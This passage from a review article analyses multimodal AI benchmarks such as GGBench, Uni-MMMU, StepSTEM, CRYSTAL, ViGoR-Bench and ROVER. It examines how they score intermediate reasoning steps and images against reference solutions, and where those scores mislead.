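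The lowest possible score is 20, which also makes weak drawings look better than they are. Nano Banana's result score of 22.81 corresponds to an average rating of about 1.14 out of 5, so nearly all of its final images received the lowest rating. Its process score of 44.83 corresponds to an average of about 2.2.

The two tracks also used different prompts. The code-writing models had to supply instructions, principles and code, and the example in their prompt was a triangle's incircle, the circle that touches all three sides. The direct image generators had to output only the drawing steps. The example in their prompt, as printed in the appendix, is faulty because the task in its title is to draw the tangents to two circles, but its steps bisect a triangle's angles to find the centre of the incircle.

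The example in the prompt may have affected some responses. On a problem that asked for a triangle with a 30° angle, Janus described how to bisect the angles of a triangle and draw its incircle. The published error analysis treats this as a failure of geometric logic, but Janus could have copied the example. It's unclear how many other responses were copied from it.

### GPT-5 as author and contestant

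According to the paper, GPT-5 wrote the reference solutions and experts reviewed them, although the appendix calls the reference steps "expert-written". GPT-5 also ranks first in the table.

This could have helped GPT-5 in two ways. First, the filters kept only problems for which a draft by GPT-5 passed every check, so problems it couldn't solve had little chance of entering the benchmark, even if Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve them. Second, the reference images show GPT-5's choice of method, labels and auxiliary lines. Since the judge compares final drawings with those images, a model that tends to make the same choices has an advantage.

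The results also contain some evidence against a large effect. GPT-5's code ran on only 79.02% of the problems and its result score was 37.36, so it often failed to reproduce solutions it had written itself. Its code also doesn't resemble the reference code especially closely. On BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, it scored 18.87, compared with 24.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

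This evidence is weaker for the choice of problems than for the style of solutions. Two programs with different wording can draw the same figure, and we can't tell from a low similarity score which problems the filters removed. A cleaner test would be to use references from several models, or from people, and check whether GPT-5 kept its lead. Its overall margin over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is three points, small enough for a modest bias in its favor to matter. The gap between GPT-5 and the weaker models is much harder to explain this way.

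### How the models fail

Wei and colleagues sort incorrect responses into four types and illustrate them with examples, without counting how often each occurs.

The first type is an error of geometric logic, usually a misapplied theorem. In the 30° problem, the solver is given a line segment AB and must find a point C so that angle ACB is 30°. The reference solution is to draw an equilateral triangle OAB and a circle around O through A and B. Angle AOB is 60°, so angle ACB is half that, or 30°, for any point C on the longer arc between A and B. GPT-5 cited the right theorem but put C on the shorter arc, where the angle is 150°. Its plan was nearly correct, and the error would be easy to miss in the text but is obvious in the drawing.

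Structural and contextual errors involve the arrangement of the figure. For example, one task was to draw a rectangle inside a circle, but the model drew a circle inside a square. Direct image generators are especially prone to such errors over several steps. Asked to draw a rectangle inside a kite, BAGEL first drew a reasonable kite with its diagonals, but then added arbitrary numbers and illegible text. Nano Banana gave several corners the same label and never drew a proper rectangle inside the kite. If only the last image were scored, the two responses would get similar scores, even though BAGEL's first step was sound.

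In a third type of error, the model treats the value it should obtain as one it can use directly. One problem asked for a 40° angle BAC with all three points on a circle, so the central angle BOC should be 80°. Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o instead rotated A by 80° in each direction to get B and C, which made the central angle 160°. The published analysis gives the resulting angle at A as 80°, but it is actually 100°, because A lies on the shorter arc between B and C. The drawing is wrong either way, but the mistake in the analysis shows that even a human-readable reference to the right theorem doesn't guarantee a correct check.

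The last type is code errors, which can occur only in the second track. When a GeoGebra program defines a triangle with corners A, B and C, the software can reserve the letters a, b and c for its sides. On a problem about parallel lines, DeepSeek-R1 tried to use one of those letters for something else, and error messages replaced the images from the second step onward. GPT-4 failed on the same problem because it referred to a point B that it had never defined.

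Such errors are weak evidence about a model's knowledge of geometry, and the model could often fix them if it received the error message. *GeoBuildBench* (2026) allows up to five rounds, running each construction program in a geometry engine and returning feedback and a picture of the current figure. GGBench allows only one attempt, so its result score combines knowledge of geometry with the ability to write correct GeoGebra code without testing it. For a developer deciding which of these to improve, the share of programs that run is at least as useful as the result score.

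### Pixel similarity and geometric validity

Besides the judge's ratings, GGBench reports three automatic measures of how closely the final image resembles the reference. PSNR is based on the differences between corresponding pixels, and SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Higher scores are better for both. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from the images, and lower scores are better.

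The measures often rank models differently from the judge. Janus has the highest SSIM of the 15 models, at 60.97, even though nearly all of its final images seem to have received the lowest rating. GPT-5 has a slightly lower SSIM, at 59.49, but almost twice Janus's result score. Nano Banana has the highest PSNR. Qwen3-VL has the best LPIPS score but a lower result score than DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

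This is partly because a small geometric error changes few pixels, while rotating a correct figure changes many. Failed programs also complicate the comparison. GPT-4o has by far the worst values on all three measures, probably because most of its programs produced no image to compare. A correlation across all the models would therefore partly reflect how often their code runs, even if the pixel measures did not reflect geometric accuracy at all.

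Similarity between programs has the same weakness as similarity between images. Gemini 2.5 Pro's code had the highest BLEU score but ran on only 32.67% of the problems. A single undefined point hardly changes the text of a program, but it can stop the whole construction. Wei and colleagues therefore rely on the judge for their main scores and treat the similarity measures as supplementary. Their overall score also correlates strongly with human ratings, though the judge has problems too.

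### Scores from 2026

In early 2026, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on GGBench, reported that Faire, a model with about 8 billion parameters, scored higher overall than GPT-5. They started from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and first trained it on worked solutions that combine text with GeoGebra code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several attempts at a problem and training favours the ones that score best. The reward covered the final answer and three properties of the figure: whether it passed geometric tests in GeoGebra, whether a vision-language model rated it readable, and whether it contained the objects described in the text.

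Faire scored 63.13 overall on GGBench and 89.11 for process. Since the overall score is the mean of process and result, its result score must be about 2 × 63.13 − 89.11 = 37.15, compared with 37.36 for GPT-5. Faire's lead therefore comes entirely from its process score. Matching the final drawings of a much larger system is still a considerable achievement for a model of its size.

On GGBench, Faire's intermediate images match its instructions and build on one another better than those of the other models, but the benchmark can't measure whether Faire used them to work out what came next. The scores therefore support a narrower claim than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that large models often jump from intention to answer, while Faire reasons through its figures. Training that rewards runnable code and figures that match the text would probably also raise the process score directly.

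Their table also includes another direct image generator, OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with a result score of 39.11. This is slightly higher than the scores of GPT-5 and Faire, so by the published scores, code doesn't outperform direct image generation for every model. If each failed program received 20 points, however, GPT-5 would score about 42 and rank above GPT-image-1. The order of these two models therefore depends on how GGBench scores programs that don't run.

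## How are intermediate steps checked against a reference solution?

GGBench's judge rates the intermediate images without seeing the reference solution. Some other benchmarks compare each step with a reference, so they need a rule for when two steps count as the same. The comparison is easy in two of *Uni-MMMU*'s tasks because the puzzles are so simple that a program can read every image and only one sequence of images is correct. StepSTEM and CRYSTAL, two benchmarks from 2026, accept steps in any form and look for the best match between them and a reference.

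### Puzzles that a program can read

*Uni-MMMU* contains 885 problems in eight tasks. In four tasks, the model generates images as intermediate steps before giving a written answer. These tasks are solving mazes, solving sliding puzzles, choosing the missing piece of a jigsaw, and drawing auxiliary lines for geometry problems. In the other four (physics, chemistry, biology and drawing a picture from code), the model first writes an explanation or description, then generates an image as the final result.

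A program can fully read only the mazes and sliding puzzles. Each maze is a six-by-six grid with black walls, white paths, a blue block for the current position and a green frame around the goal. The generating program carves each maze without loops, so there is exactly one direct route, and keeps the maze only if that route takes between two and ten moves. The model names a move, draws the resulting maze, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. It then lists all its moves. The sliding puzzles work the same way on a three-by-three board of coloured squares. A search program discards any puzzle with more than one shortest solution.

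To check a maze image, a parser divides it into 36 cells and compares their pixels with a fixed palette. A cell counts as a wall only if more than 75% of its pixels are closer to the wall colour than to any other. For sliding puzzles, one colour has to fill at least 80% of a cell. If the parser can't classify a cell, it marks the cell with a question mark, and the image can't match the reference.

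The benchmark then calculates four scores:

- **Image step accuracy** is the number of images that match their reference state, divided by the number of moves in the reference route.
- **Image sample accuracy** is 1 if every image in the sequence matches, and otherwise 0.
- **Text step accuracy** is the share of moves in the final list that match the reference move in the same position.
- **Text sample accuracy** is 1 if the whole list matches, and otherwise 0.

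Suppose the correct route is right, right, down, down. A model names all four moves correctly but does not move the blue block in its third image.

| Move | Move in the final list | Image after the move | Image matches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Block one cell to the right of the start | Yes |
| 2 | Right | Block two cells to the right | Yes |
| 3 | Down | Block still two cells to the right | No |
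| 4 | Down | Block at the goal | Yes |

Image step accuracy is 3/4, or 75%, and image sample accuracy is 0%. Both text scores are 100%. Outcome-only scoring would count this response as a complete success, but the image scores locate the error at the third step.

The parser doesn't measure how serious a fault is. If the model had moved the block correctly in image 3 but drawn one wall 30% too narrow, only 70% of that cell would be black and the image would still fail. Comparing moves by position can also penalize a small mistake too heavily. If the model left out one "right" and wrote "right, down, down", only the first and third positions would match, even though all three moves are part of the route and in the right order.

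### Low image scores, higher text scores

Models score far higher on the written answers than on the images. The table below gives all scores in percent. For mazes and sliding puzzles, each pair lists step accuracy, then sample accuracy. The last two models answer in text only.

| Model | Geometry solutions | Geometry drawings | Maze text | Maze images | Sliding text | Sliding images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
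| GPT-4.1 + GPT-image | 17.1 | 25.7 | 49.0 / 18.1 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 25.6 / 2.4 | 8.4 / 0.0 |
| Nano Banana | 47.8 | 21.4 | 23.3 / 4.7 | 1.8 / 0.0 | 6.2 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| BAGEL | 32.8 | 8.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.4 | – | 56.1 / 9.4 | – | 24.0 / 2.4 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | – | 51.3 / 8.7 | – | 44.7 / 39.3 | – |

In the first row, GPT-4.1 writes the text and calls GPT-image to draw. This pair got 18.1% of the full maze answers right in text but only 0.7% of the full image sequences. A total of 149 mazes would fit all the published maze percentages, since each would then equal a whole number of mazes. That would mean the pair listed the correct route for 27 mazes and drew it correctly for one.

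Much of this gap comes from images that the parser couldn't read. An appendix to *Uni-MMMU* reports that 84% of the pair's maze images contained at least one unclassifiable cell. The figure was 100% for BAGEL, which tended to add meaningless symbols, but only 15% for Nano Banana. Nano Banana's image step accuracy was still 1.8%, so most of its images were legible but showed the wrong state. The two systems have almost the same image scores, but a developer would need to fix drawing precision in BAGEL and move tracking in Nano Banana.

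The geometry task scores drawing and solving separately. Its 140 problems come with written instructions for the auxiliary lines, so the model doesn't have to plan them. The model first adds the lines to the figure, then solves the problem with its own drawing in view. One judge model marks the drawing right or wrong, and another accepts the solution only if both its logic and its conclusion are correct. Nano Banana scored 21.4% on the drawings and 47.8% on the solutions, so at least 26.4% of the problems (47.8 − 21.4) must have a correct solution and a wrong drawing. A model can often solve a problem from the original figure and the wording of the instructions. Since the logic of these solutions also passed the judge's check, they aren't necessarily cases of outcome-hacking.

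Replacing the parser with a looser comparison can give high scores to incorrect images, as the jigsaw task shows. The model has to complete a picture twice, once with each of two candidate pieces, and then choose the piece that fits. A program called DreamSim measures how similar the completed pictures look to the correct ones. OmniGen2, an open unified model, copied the incomplete picture every time. It still scored 70.3 out of 100 for its images, the third-highest score among six models, because three quarters of each picture was already right. It chose the correct piece 48% of the time, which is about chance.

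### Supplying the correct images

Each problem has stored reference steps, so researchers can give them to the model and see whether its answers improve. *Uni-MMMU* compares GPT-4.1's answers without intermediate images, with images it requested from GPT-image, and with the reference images in place of the generated ones.

| Written answers correct (%) | No images | Own images | Reference images |
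|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, single moves | 56.1 | 49.0 | 68.1 |
| Maze, full route | 9.4 | 18.1 | 24.8 |
| Sliding puzzle, full solution | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Jigsaw | 78.0 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| Geometry | 16.4 | 17.1 | 27.8 |

Reference images helped on every task. They removed nearly all the difficulty from jigsaws, which suggests that GPT-4.1 could judge a completed picture well but didn't reliably get one from GPT-image. In the science tasks, where the final result is an image, GPT-image alone scored 55.4. The score rose to 61.8 when GPT-4.1 explained the expected outcome first, and to 84.0 with reference intermediate steps.

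In the mazes, the reference images show the block's position after every move, so a model could work out the whole route by comparing consecutive images. The pair still listed only about a quarter of the routes correctly. Better drawing alone would probably not have been enough, since GPT-4.1 also seems to have misread correct drawings.

*Uni-MMMU* also concludes that imperfect images made by the model itself significantly improve its final accuracy, but the evidence for this is much weaker. On geometry, the difference between 16.4% and 17.1% is one problem out of 140. The sliding-puzzle scores are consistent with a set of 84 puzzles, which would mean the model solved two (2.4%) both with and without its own images, and three with the reference images. The jigsaw gain is about three puzzles out of 150.

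In the mazes, the score for complete routes rose from about 14 to 27, but the score for individual moves fell. Working from one image to the next may have made mistakes cumulative, so that a model that went wrong early also got the later moves wrong, while one that stayed on course got the whole route right. But fewer than 1% of the pair's images matched the reference, so correct images can't account for most of the gain. GPT-4.1 may have been able to read images that the parser rejected. It may also have benefited from handling one move at a time, which it could have done without any images. A control with the same series of turns but no images would help distinguish these explanations.

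*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) extends the comparison with mazes and three other kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty. It tests written reasoning without images, as well as direct answers and supplied reference images. It also finds that giving Qwen3.5-9B only the latest reference image, instead of the whole series, makes little difference.

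*UniG2U-Bench* gives another reason not to generalize from the maze result. It compares models' scores when they answer directly with their scores when they generate an image first. Generating an image first lowered the geometry score of OneCAT-3B, a small unified model, by 17 points and its sliding-puzzle score by about 8. It changed OmniGen2's maze score by less than a third of a point.

Newer models have made uneven progress on these tasks. *SenseNova-U1.5*, the September 2026 report on a unified model with separate 8-billion-parameter networks for understanding and generation, gives the model's scores as 86.0% on jigsaws, 17.3% on full maze routes, 0% on sliding puzzles and 15.0% on geometry. Its predecessor, SenseNova-U1-SFT, did better on three of the four, with 87.3%, 28.6%, 0% and 24.2%. The predecessor's maze score is also higher than the 24.8% that GPT-4.1 reached with reference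 images. However, the report gives scores only for the written answers, not for the intermediate images. It therefore uses a benchmark designed for process evaluation as an outcome-only test, and doesn't show whether the newer model draws better mazes than its predecessor.

### Matching free-form steps to several solutions

A parser is of little use for checking solutions to physics problems, which can vary in length and use different diagrams. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces StepSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems with reference solutions that combine text and images. Most come from engineering (111) and physics (94). Eight experts selected problems where the picture is essential or makes the solution much shorter. The reference solutions average 7.2 steps, of which 3.3 are visual. Experts also drew boxes around the important regions of each image.

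In StepSTEM, 72 problems have a second reference solution, and 14 of these have a third. The experts looked for alternative solutions themselves and also asked AI models to propose some, but kept only those that took a substantially different approach. StepSTEM scores a response against each reference separately and keeps the best score.

For text, it first measures how closely each step in the response relates to each step in the reference, using the attention weights of a language model, Qwen3.5-9B. These weights reflect how strongly the model connects each word in one step with the words in the other. Dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building up from smaller ones, then finds the best overall match. Steps may remain unmatched, but matches may not cross, so if reference step 2 matches response step 3, reference step 4 can't match response step 1.

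Let M(i, j) be the similarity between reference step i and response step j, and D(i, j) the best total for the first i reference steps and the first j response steps. The usual recurrence for such an alignment is

D(i, j) = max { D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1) + M(i, j) }

with D(i, 0) = D(0, j) = 0. The three options are to skip the reference step, skip the response step, or match the two.

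For example, the reference solution for the pentagon might have four steps: (1) draw the perpendicular, (2) mark the midpoint M, (3) find Q, and (4) mark off the length AQ around the circle. A model writes three steps, the second of which both marks M and finds Q. Each cell in the table gives an invented similarity, followed by the best total D in brackets.

| Reference step | Response A: perpendicular | Response B: M and Q together | Response C: mark off AQ |
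|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perpendicular | 0.9 (0.9) | 0.2 (0.9) | 0.1 (0.9) |
| 2. Midpoint M | 0.2 (0.9) | 0.6 (1.5) | 0.1 (1.5) |
| 3. Point Q | 0.1 (0.9) | 0.8 (1.7) | 0.3 (1.8) |
| 4. Mark off AQ | 0.1 (0.9) | 0.3 (1.7) | 0.7 (2.4) |

The best total, in the bottom right corner, is 2.4, which comes from matching 1 with A, 3 with B and 4 with C, and skipping reference step 2. StepSTEM's local text score is the average similarity of the matched pairs, here 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. StepSTEM allows skips so that a model loses no points for combining two steps, as this one did.

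But the model would also lose nothing for leaving them out. If it never found M or Q and wrote only A and C, the matched pairs would have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the average would again be 0.8. Putting B before A wouldn't lower the score either, because the alignment would drop B and keep A and C. On its own, the local text score therefore measures how well the matched steps fit, and it may not fall when the model skips a step the construction needs.

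StepSTEM partly makes up for this with a global score. Qwen3.5-9B, now acting as a judge, receives the whole response and a list of key points from the reference, and decides whether the response covers each point. This should catch a missing Q if the list includes it. In a small check, human experts used a stricter rule, counting how many reference steps the response covered in order before the first gap. The response with only A and C would score 1/4 under that rule.

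For images, StepSTEM instead uses a neural network to compare each marked region in the reference with patches of the generated images, and keeps the highest similarity. This comparison ignores the order of the images. To discourage a model from repeating one generic diagram, StepSTEM applies a mild penalty when the same generated image is the best match for several reference steps. The penalty is about 13% if one image is the best match for all three visual steps in a reference, and it never exceeds 20%.

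### What StepSTEM's scores distinguish

StepSTEM averages the local text and image scores in proportion to the number of text and image steps in the reference. It then combines this local score L with the global score G:

Fused score = √((L² + G²) / 2)

The table shows final accuracy on the 269 problems with a written answer, along with the process scores. All are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Final accuracy | Local text | Local image | Global text | Global image | Fused |
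|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 + GPT-Image | 33.21 | 57.72 | 61.83 | 74.46 | 88.21 | 71.52 |
| BAGEL | 4.83 | 30.64 | 54.15 | 50.34 | 48.70 | 47.38 |
| OmniGen2 | 3.35 | 23.58 | 59.05 | 45.97 | 45.91 | 45.04 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.37 | 24.20 | 53.20 | 38.72 | 19.16 | 40.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.29 | 66.13 | 0 | 71.49 | 0 | 38.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.29 | 61.38 | 0 | 74.98 | 0 | 37.87 |

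Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have the highest final accuracy, but they can't generate images, so they receive zero for every visual step and have the lowest fused scores. Janus-Pro has a higher fused score than either of them, although it answers almost nothing correctly. The fused score is therefore a poor measure of which model reasons better when only one of them can generate images.

The local image score differs little between models that can generate images. Janus-Pro gets 53.20 and GPT-5.4 with GPT-Image gets 61.83, a gap of less than nine points, while their global image scores are 69 points apart. Visual features from two unrelated diagrams can be fairly similar, so a local image score of around 50 may mean very little.

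Within a single model, correct answers come with higher process scores. GPT-5.4 with GPT-Image had an average fused score of 78.41 on the problems it answered correctly and 68.81 on the others. The averages were 81.43 and 64.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana), and 42.86 and 35.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Most of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on correct and wrong answers comes from coverage of the key points. Its global text score was 87.27 on correct answers and 61.74 on wrong ones, while its local text score differed by only about eight points. This fits the weakness in the worked example, since wrong solutions often contained steps that resembled the reference but missed something it required. Part of the gap may be automatic, because a wrong answer can't cover any key point that states the correct result. Easier problems could also raise both accuracy and process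 scores.

The choice of reference can matter a lot, as in a problem where two masses rotate about a point and the solver has to find their angular momentum. One reference calculates it for each mass directly, and the other uses the inertia tensor, which describes how the mass is distributed around the point. GPT-5.4 with GPT-Image took the direct route and scored 0.65, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tensor and scored 0.70. Both solutions were correct, but with only one of the references, one of them would probably have scored much lower. Even a correct solution that follows a listed route can score far below 1, so a score of 0.65 doesn't mean that 65% of the steps were correct.

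### Precision and recall over steps

In *Beyond Final Answers*, Barrios and Jin (2026) score missing steps directly. Their benchmark, CRYSTAL, has 6,372 questions about images from five existing datasets. Responses are text only, so the steps are written observations and inferences rather than drawings. The reference solutions average 11.6 steps.

Four open models wrote candidate reference steps after seeing the correct answer. A program grouped steps with similar meanings and kept one from each group. A fifth model and then a human annotator checked the result.

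To score a response, a sentence encoder turns every step into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two steps can match if their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely these lists align, is at least 0.35. Each step can be used only once. If a response has p steps, the reference has g, and m pairs match, then

Precision = m / p

Recall = m / g

Match F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

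Precision falls when a response contains steps that aren't in the reference, and recall falls when it leaves out reference steps. In the pentagon example, the three-step response has a precision of 1, a recall of 3/4 and a Match F1 of 0.86. Without B, recall drops to 2/4 and Match F1 to 0.67. Unlike StepSTEM's local text score, this measure detects the missing construction of Q. But it also gives the complete response a lower score because that response describes M and Q in one sentence.

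Barrios and Jin tested 20 models and found that precision was clearly higher than recall in 19 of them, a pattern they call "cherry-picking". The last column below is each model's average number of steps divided by the reference average of 11.6. This ratio isn't in their results.

| Model | Final accuracy (%) | Precision | Recall | Match F1 | Steps | Steps / 11.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.99 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 0.612 | 5.29 | 0.46 |
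| GPT-5-mini | 55.59 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 0.773 | 7.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.95 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 17.10 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 47.35 | 0.974 | 0.416 | 0.564 | 4.64 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.66 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 3.94 | 0.34 |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of all 20 models but covered less than half of the reference steps. GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate but had the highest Match F1.

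The last column suggests that the GPT models and LLaVA have low recall mostly because their responses are short, which is a simpler explanation than cherry-picking. Each step can match only once, so a response with five steps can cover at most five of twelve reference steps. The recall of these models is close to the limit set by the length of their responses. It can be slightly higher than the ratio in the table because recall is averaged over questions with references of different lengths.

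The instructions probably contributed to this. One version of the prompt for the models that wrote the references described 15 to 20 items as typical. The prompt for the tested models asked for enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler", so a model that followed this instruction well would lose recall.

Barrios and Jin reply that the omissions are genuine because Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a recall of 0.765, which shows that models can cover the reference steps. But Gemini wrote 17 steps per question, and its ability to cover a step doesn't show that the step was necessary. One question asks whether the "Z" key is visible in a photograph of a keyboard, and the ten reference steps describe several other keys individually. A model that wrote only "The visible keys are number and navigation keys, so there is no Z" would have given the whole argument, but it would match one of the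 ten steps, for a recall of 0.1 and a Match F1 of 0.18.

The paper's example of a lucky guess gets almost the same score, a Match F1 of 0.15. LLaVA was asked which of three game consoles was the smallest and correctly chose the middle one, but it also stated that this console was larger than the others. A low score can therefore come from contradictory reasoning or from a short valid argument, and someone has to read the response to find out which. The published averages also combine correct and incorrect answers, so they don't show how often a right answer had poor step coverage.

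High precision also calls for some caution. LLaVA answered three quarters of the questions incorrectly, yet 96% of its steps matched the reference. Some of these steps may have been correct observations before a bad inference, but the threshold also lets through some false matches. A human annotator checked 100 pairs of steps and agreed with the encoder on 84. In the other 16, the encoder had accepted a match that the annotator rejected. These made up 30% of the 53 pairs above the threshold. The share could be lower in ordinary use, since the sample deliberately included many borderline pairs.

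CRYSTAL also has a version of the score that accounts for order. It finds the longest series of matched steps that appear in the same order as in the reference, and calculates its share of all matched steps. For GPT-5-mini this share was 0.56. None of the models with the best Match F1 scores exceeded 0.60, which Barrios and Jin interpret as a failure to organize reasoning coherently. Steps out of order would be a serious fault in a calculation, but in the keyboard question it makes no difference which key the model mentions first.

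### Valid solutions that match no reference

Barrios and Jin acknowledge that their references may not include every valid path. StepSTEM reduces this limitation but doesn't remove it, as 211 of its 283 problems have only one reference. Only one of its 30 mathematics problems has a second. The experts may have found no substantially different alternative for many of these problems, but a model could still find one.

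Even a sliding puzzle with one shortest solution usually has many longer ones, and *Uni-MMMU* gives a sample accuracy of zero to a model that reaches the goal in two extra moves. This is fair insofar as the task asks for the shortest solution, but the score doesn't distinguish between a longer legal solution and a sequence in which tiles change colour or jump across the board.

A program could make that distinction without a reference solution. Once the parser has turned the images into grids, the program can easily check whether each grid follows from the previous one by a legal move and whether the last one is the goal. Any legal route to the goal would pass, however long. GeoGebra's built-in tests could do the same for GGBench's constructions.

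Such checks need exact rules and images that a program can read. The mazes and sliding puzzles make up only about a quarter of *Uni-MMMU*, which relies on judge models for geometry, science and code. *Uni-MMMU* also notes that computer-generated puzzles lack the noise and visual variety of real images. A hand-drawn force diagram has no fixed palette or complete list of legal moves, so graders have to compare it with a reference or ask a judge whether it is right.

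## Does a better plan or process lead to a better final result?

A better plan or process often leads to a better final result, but not always. Models that write better plans or show better intermediate images also tend to produce better final results, though this could be because strong models are better at everything. A more informative test gives one model a plan, or makes it work in steps, and measures how its final results change. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 allow this kind of comparison. In general, a written plan helps when the model can draw what the plan describes, but extra drawing steps can cancel out the benefit.

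### One image or a planned sequence

*ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives models an image and an instruction to change it. Its 918 tasks are of 20 types, such as sorting rubbish into the right bins, showing what happens when tectonic plates move, and solving mazes, Sudoku puzzles and equations. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges each response against a reference image or text, giving four scores for the process and four for the result.

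| Property | Process score, 0 to 100 | Result score, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Background consistency | How well the sequence preserves what should stay the same | Whether the final image preserves it |
| Rule obedience | The percentage of frames that follow the instruction | Whether the final image follows it, for example without crossing a maze wall |
| Visual quality | How clear and free of flicker or noise the frames are | Whether the final image is realistic and undistorted |
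| Reasoning | Whether the edits move towards the correct solution | Whether the final state matches the reference |

The last result score is called reasoning success. Each track also has an overall score, the plain average of its four scores.

Han and colleagues tested three proprietary image models with and without an external planner. Without the planner, the model drew its answer as a single image. With it, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the task into steps, and the image model drew them one after another. The table shows the result scores without the planner, then with it.

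| Model | Background | Rules | Visual quality | Reasoning success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2 → 66.3 | 62.0 → 54.5 | 95.1 → 83.9 | 46.4 → 40.2 | 68.4 → 61.2 |
| Nano Banana | 57.0 → 63.8 | 30.9 → 36.8 | 86.7 → 79.1 | 16.3 → 22.3 | 47.7 → 50.5 |
| GPT-image-1 | 57.5 → 27.8 | 29.3 → 25.7 | 87.6 → 52.0 | 13.4 → 19.7 | 46.9 → 31.3 |

The planner lowered the average score of two of the three models but raised reasoning success for two of them. GPT-image-1 was in both groups, solving about 58 more of the 918 tasks with the planner while its average fell by almost 16 points. Lower background and visual quality scores took 16.3 points off its average, and the gain in reasoning success added back only 1.6.

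Visual quality fell for all three models, probably because every step redraws the picture and small defects build up. The drop matters to someone who wants a clean picture, but visual quality is weak evidence of whether the model found the answer. GPT-image-1 without a planner averages 55.5 on the maze tasks although it solves only 5% of the mazes, because it nearly always preserves the maze and draws it cleanly. Reasoning success is therefore the better measure of whether planning helped, although the judge's result ratings matched those of human experts only 78.6% of the time.

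Han and colleagues conclude that step-by-step planning makes the process easier to interpret but doesn't guarantee a more accurate result. Nano Banana Pro's scores support this, since it did worse on all four measures of the result. They suggest that a model may "think" correctly but fail to "draw" accurately, and that small errors in early steps grow into larger ones.

Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't confirm either, because with a planner the image model both receives a plan and has to draw several images instead of one. Nano Banana Pro's success rate without a planner was about three times that of the other two models. It may already have been able to solve many of the tasks, in which case it had less to gain from a plan and was still hurt by the extra drawing. A fairer test of planning would have the planner write out the solution and the image model draw it once.

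The process scores are more useful for comparing systems, if one uses the reasoning score rather than the average. Across the eleven systems on Han and colleagues' leaderboard that produce a sequence of images or a video, the reasoning score for the process correlates at about 0.89 with reasoning success. The average can mislead. Kling 1.6, a video model, has an average process score of 43.2, well above the 24.3 of the open model Uni-CoT, but its reasoning success is only 1.6%, against Uni-CoT's 3.1%. Most of Kling's process score comes from clean frames and a stable background.

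A model can also get better at a narrow task without showing a plan or intermediate steps. Han and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an open image editor that solved 2% of the benchmark's mazes, on 10,000 larger mazes. Training on solved examples raised its success rate to 39%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 97%, compared with 11% for Nano Banana Pro. The trained model still draws its answer as a single image.

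### Good reasoning and a wrong picture

*ROVER* (Liang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) scores the written reasoning, the final image and the agreement between them. Of its 1,312 tasks, 908 require an image and 404 require a text answer. In the image tasks, the model receives one or more pictures and a prompt that requires some reasoning, such as a request to show a courtyard from above or to predict the effect of a storm.

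GPT-4.1 gives each response three main scores:

- **Written reasoning** covers the logic, the use of relevant knowledge and the completeness of the text.
- **Final image** measures how well the picture matches a description of the correct result.
- **Alignment** measures how well the picture agrees with the model's own reasoning.

The next table gives these scores for Nano Banana. It also shows BAGEL's image scores when it draws directly and when it writes out its reasoning first.

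| Subject | Nano Banana: reasoning | Nano Banana: alignment | Nano Banana: image | BAGEL: image, drawn directly | BAGEL: image, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 64.8 | 88.8 | 77.3 | 35.9 | 54.0 |
| Culture and art | 68.1 | 81.9 | 76.6 | 49.2 | 63.7 |
| Common sense | 61.8 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 42.0 | 55.9 |
| Logic and mathematics | 78.6 | 66.1 | 55.1 | 27.1 | 20.8 |

Nano Banana's reasoning scores are highest in logic and mathematics, where its image scores are lowest. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 show the same pattern, with reasoning scores around 75 and image scores of 42.6 and 45.8.

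Nano Banana's alignment score is also at its lowest in this subject, which suggests that a good part of the loss occurs after the reasoning. If the model had worked out a wrong solution and drawn it faithfully, its image score would be low but its alignment would be high. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the judge may give a high mark to a derivation that is well organized but incorrect. The alignment score also doesn't distinguish between failing to use the plan and using it but drawing badly.

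When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before generating an image, its image scores rose by 14 to 18 points in three subjects but fell by 6 in logic and mathematics. A worse plan doesn't explain the drop, because its reasoning in logic and mathematics scored 57.7, about as high as in the other subjects. Its alignment score there was only 26.2, compared with at least 64 elsewhere. The plans were apparently of little use because BAGEL couldn't turn them into diagrams.

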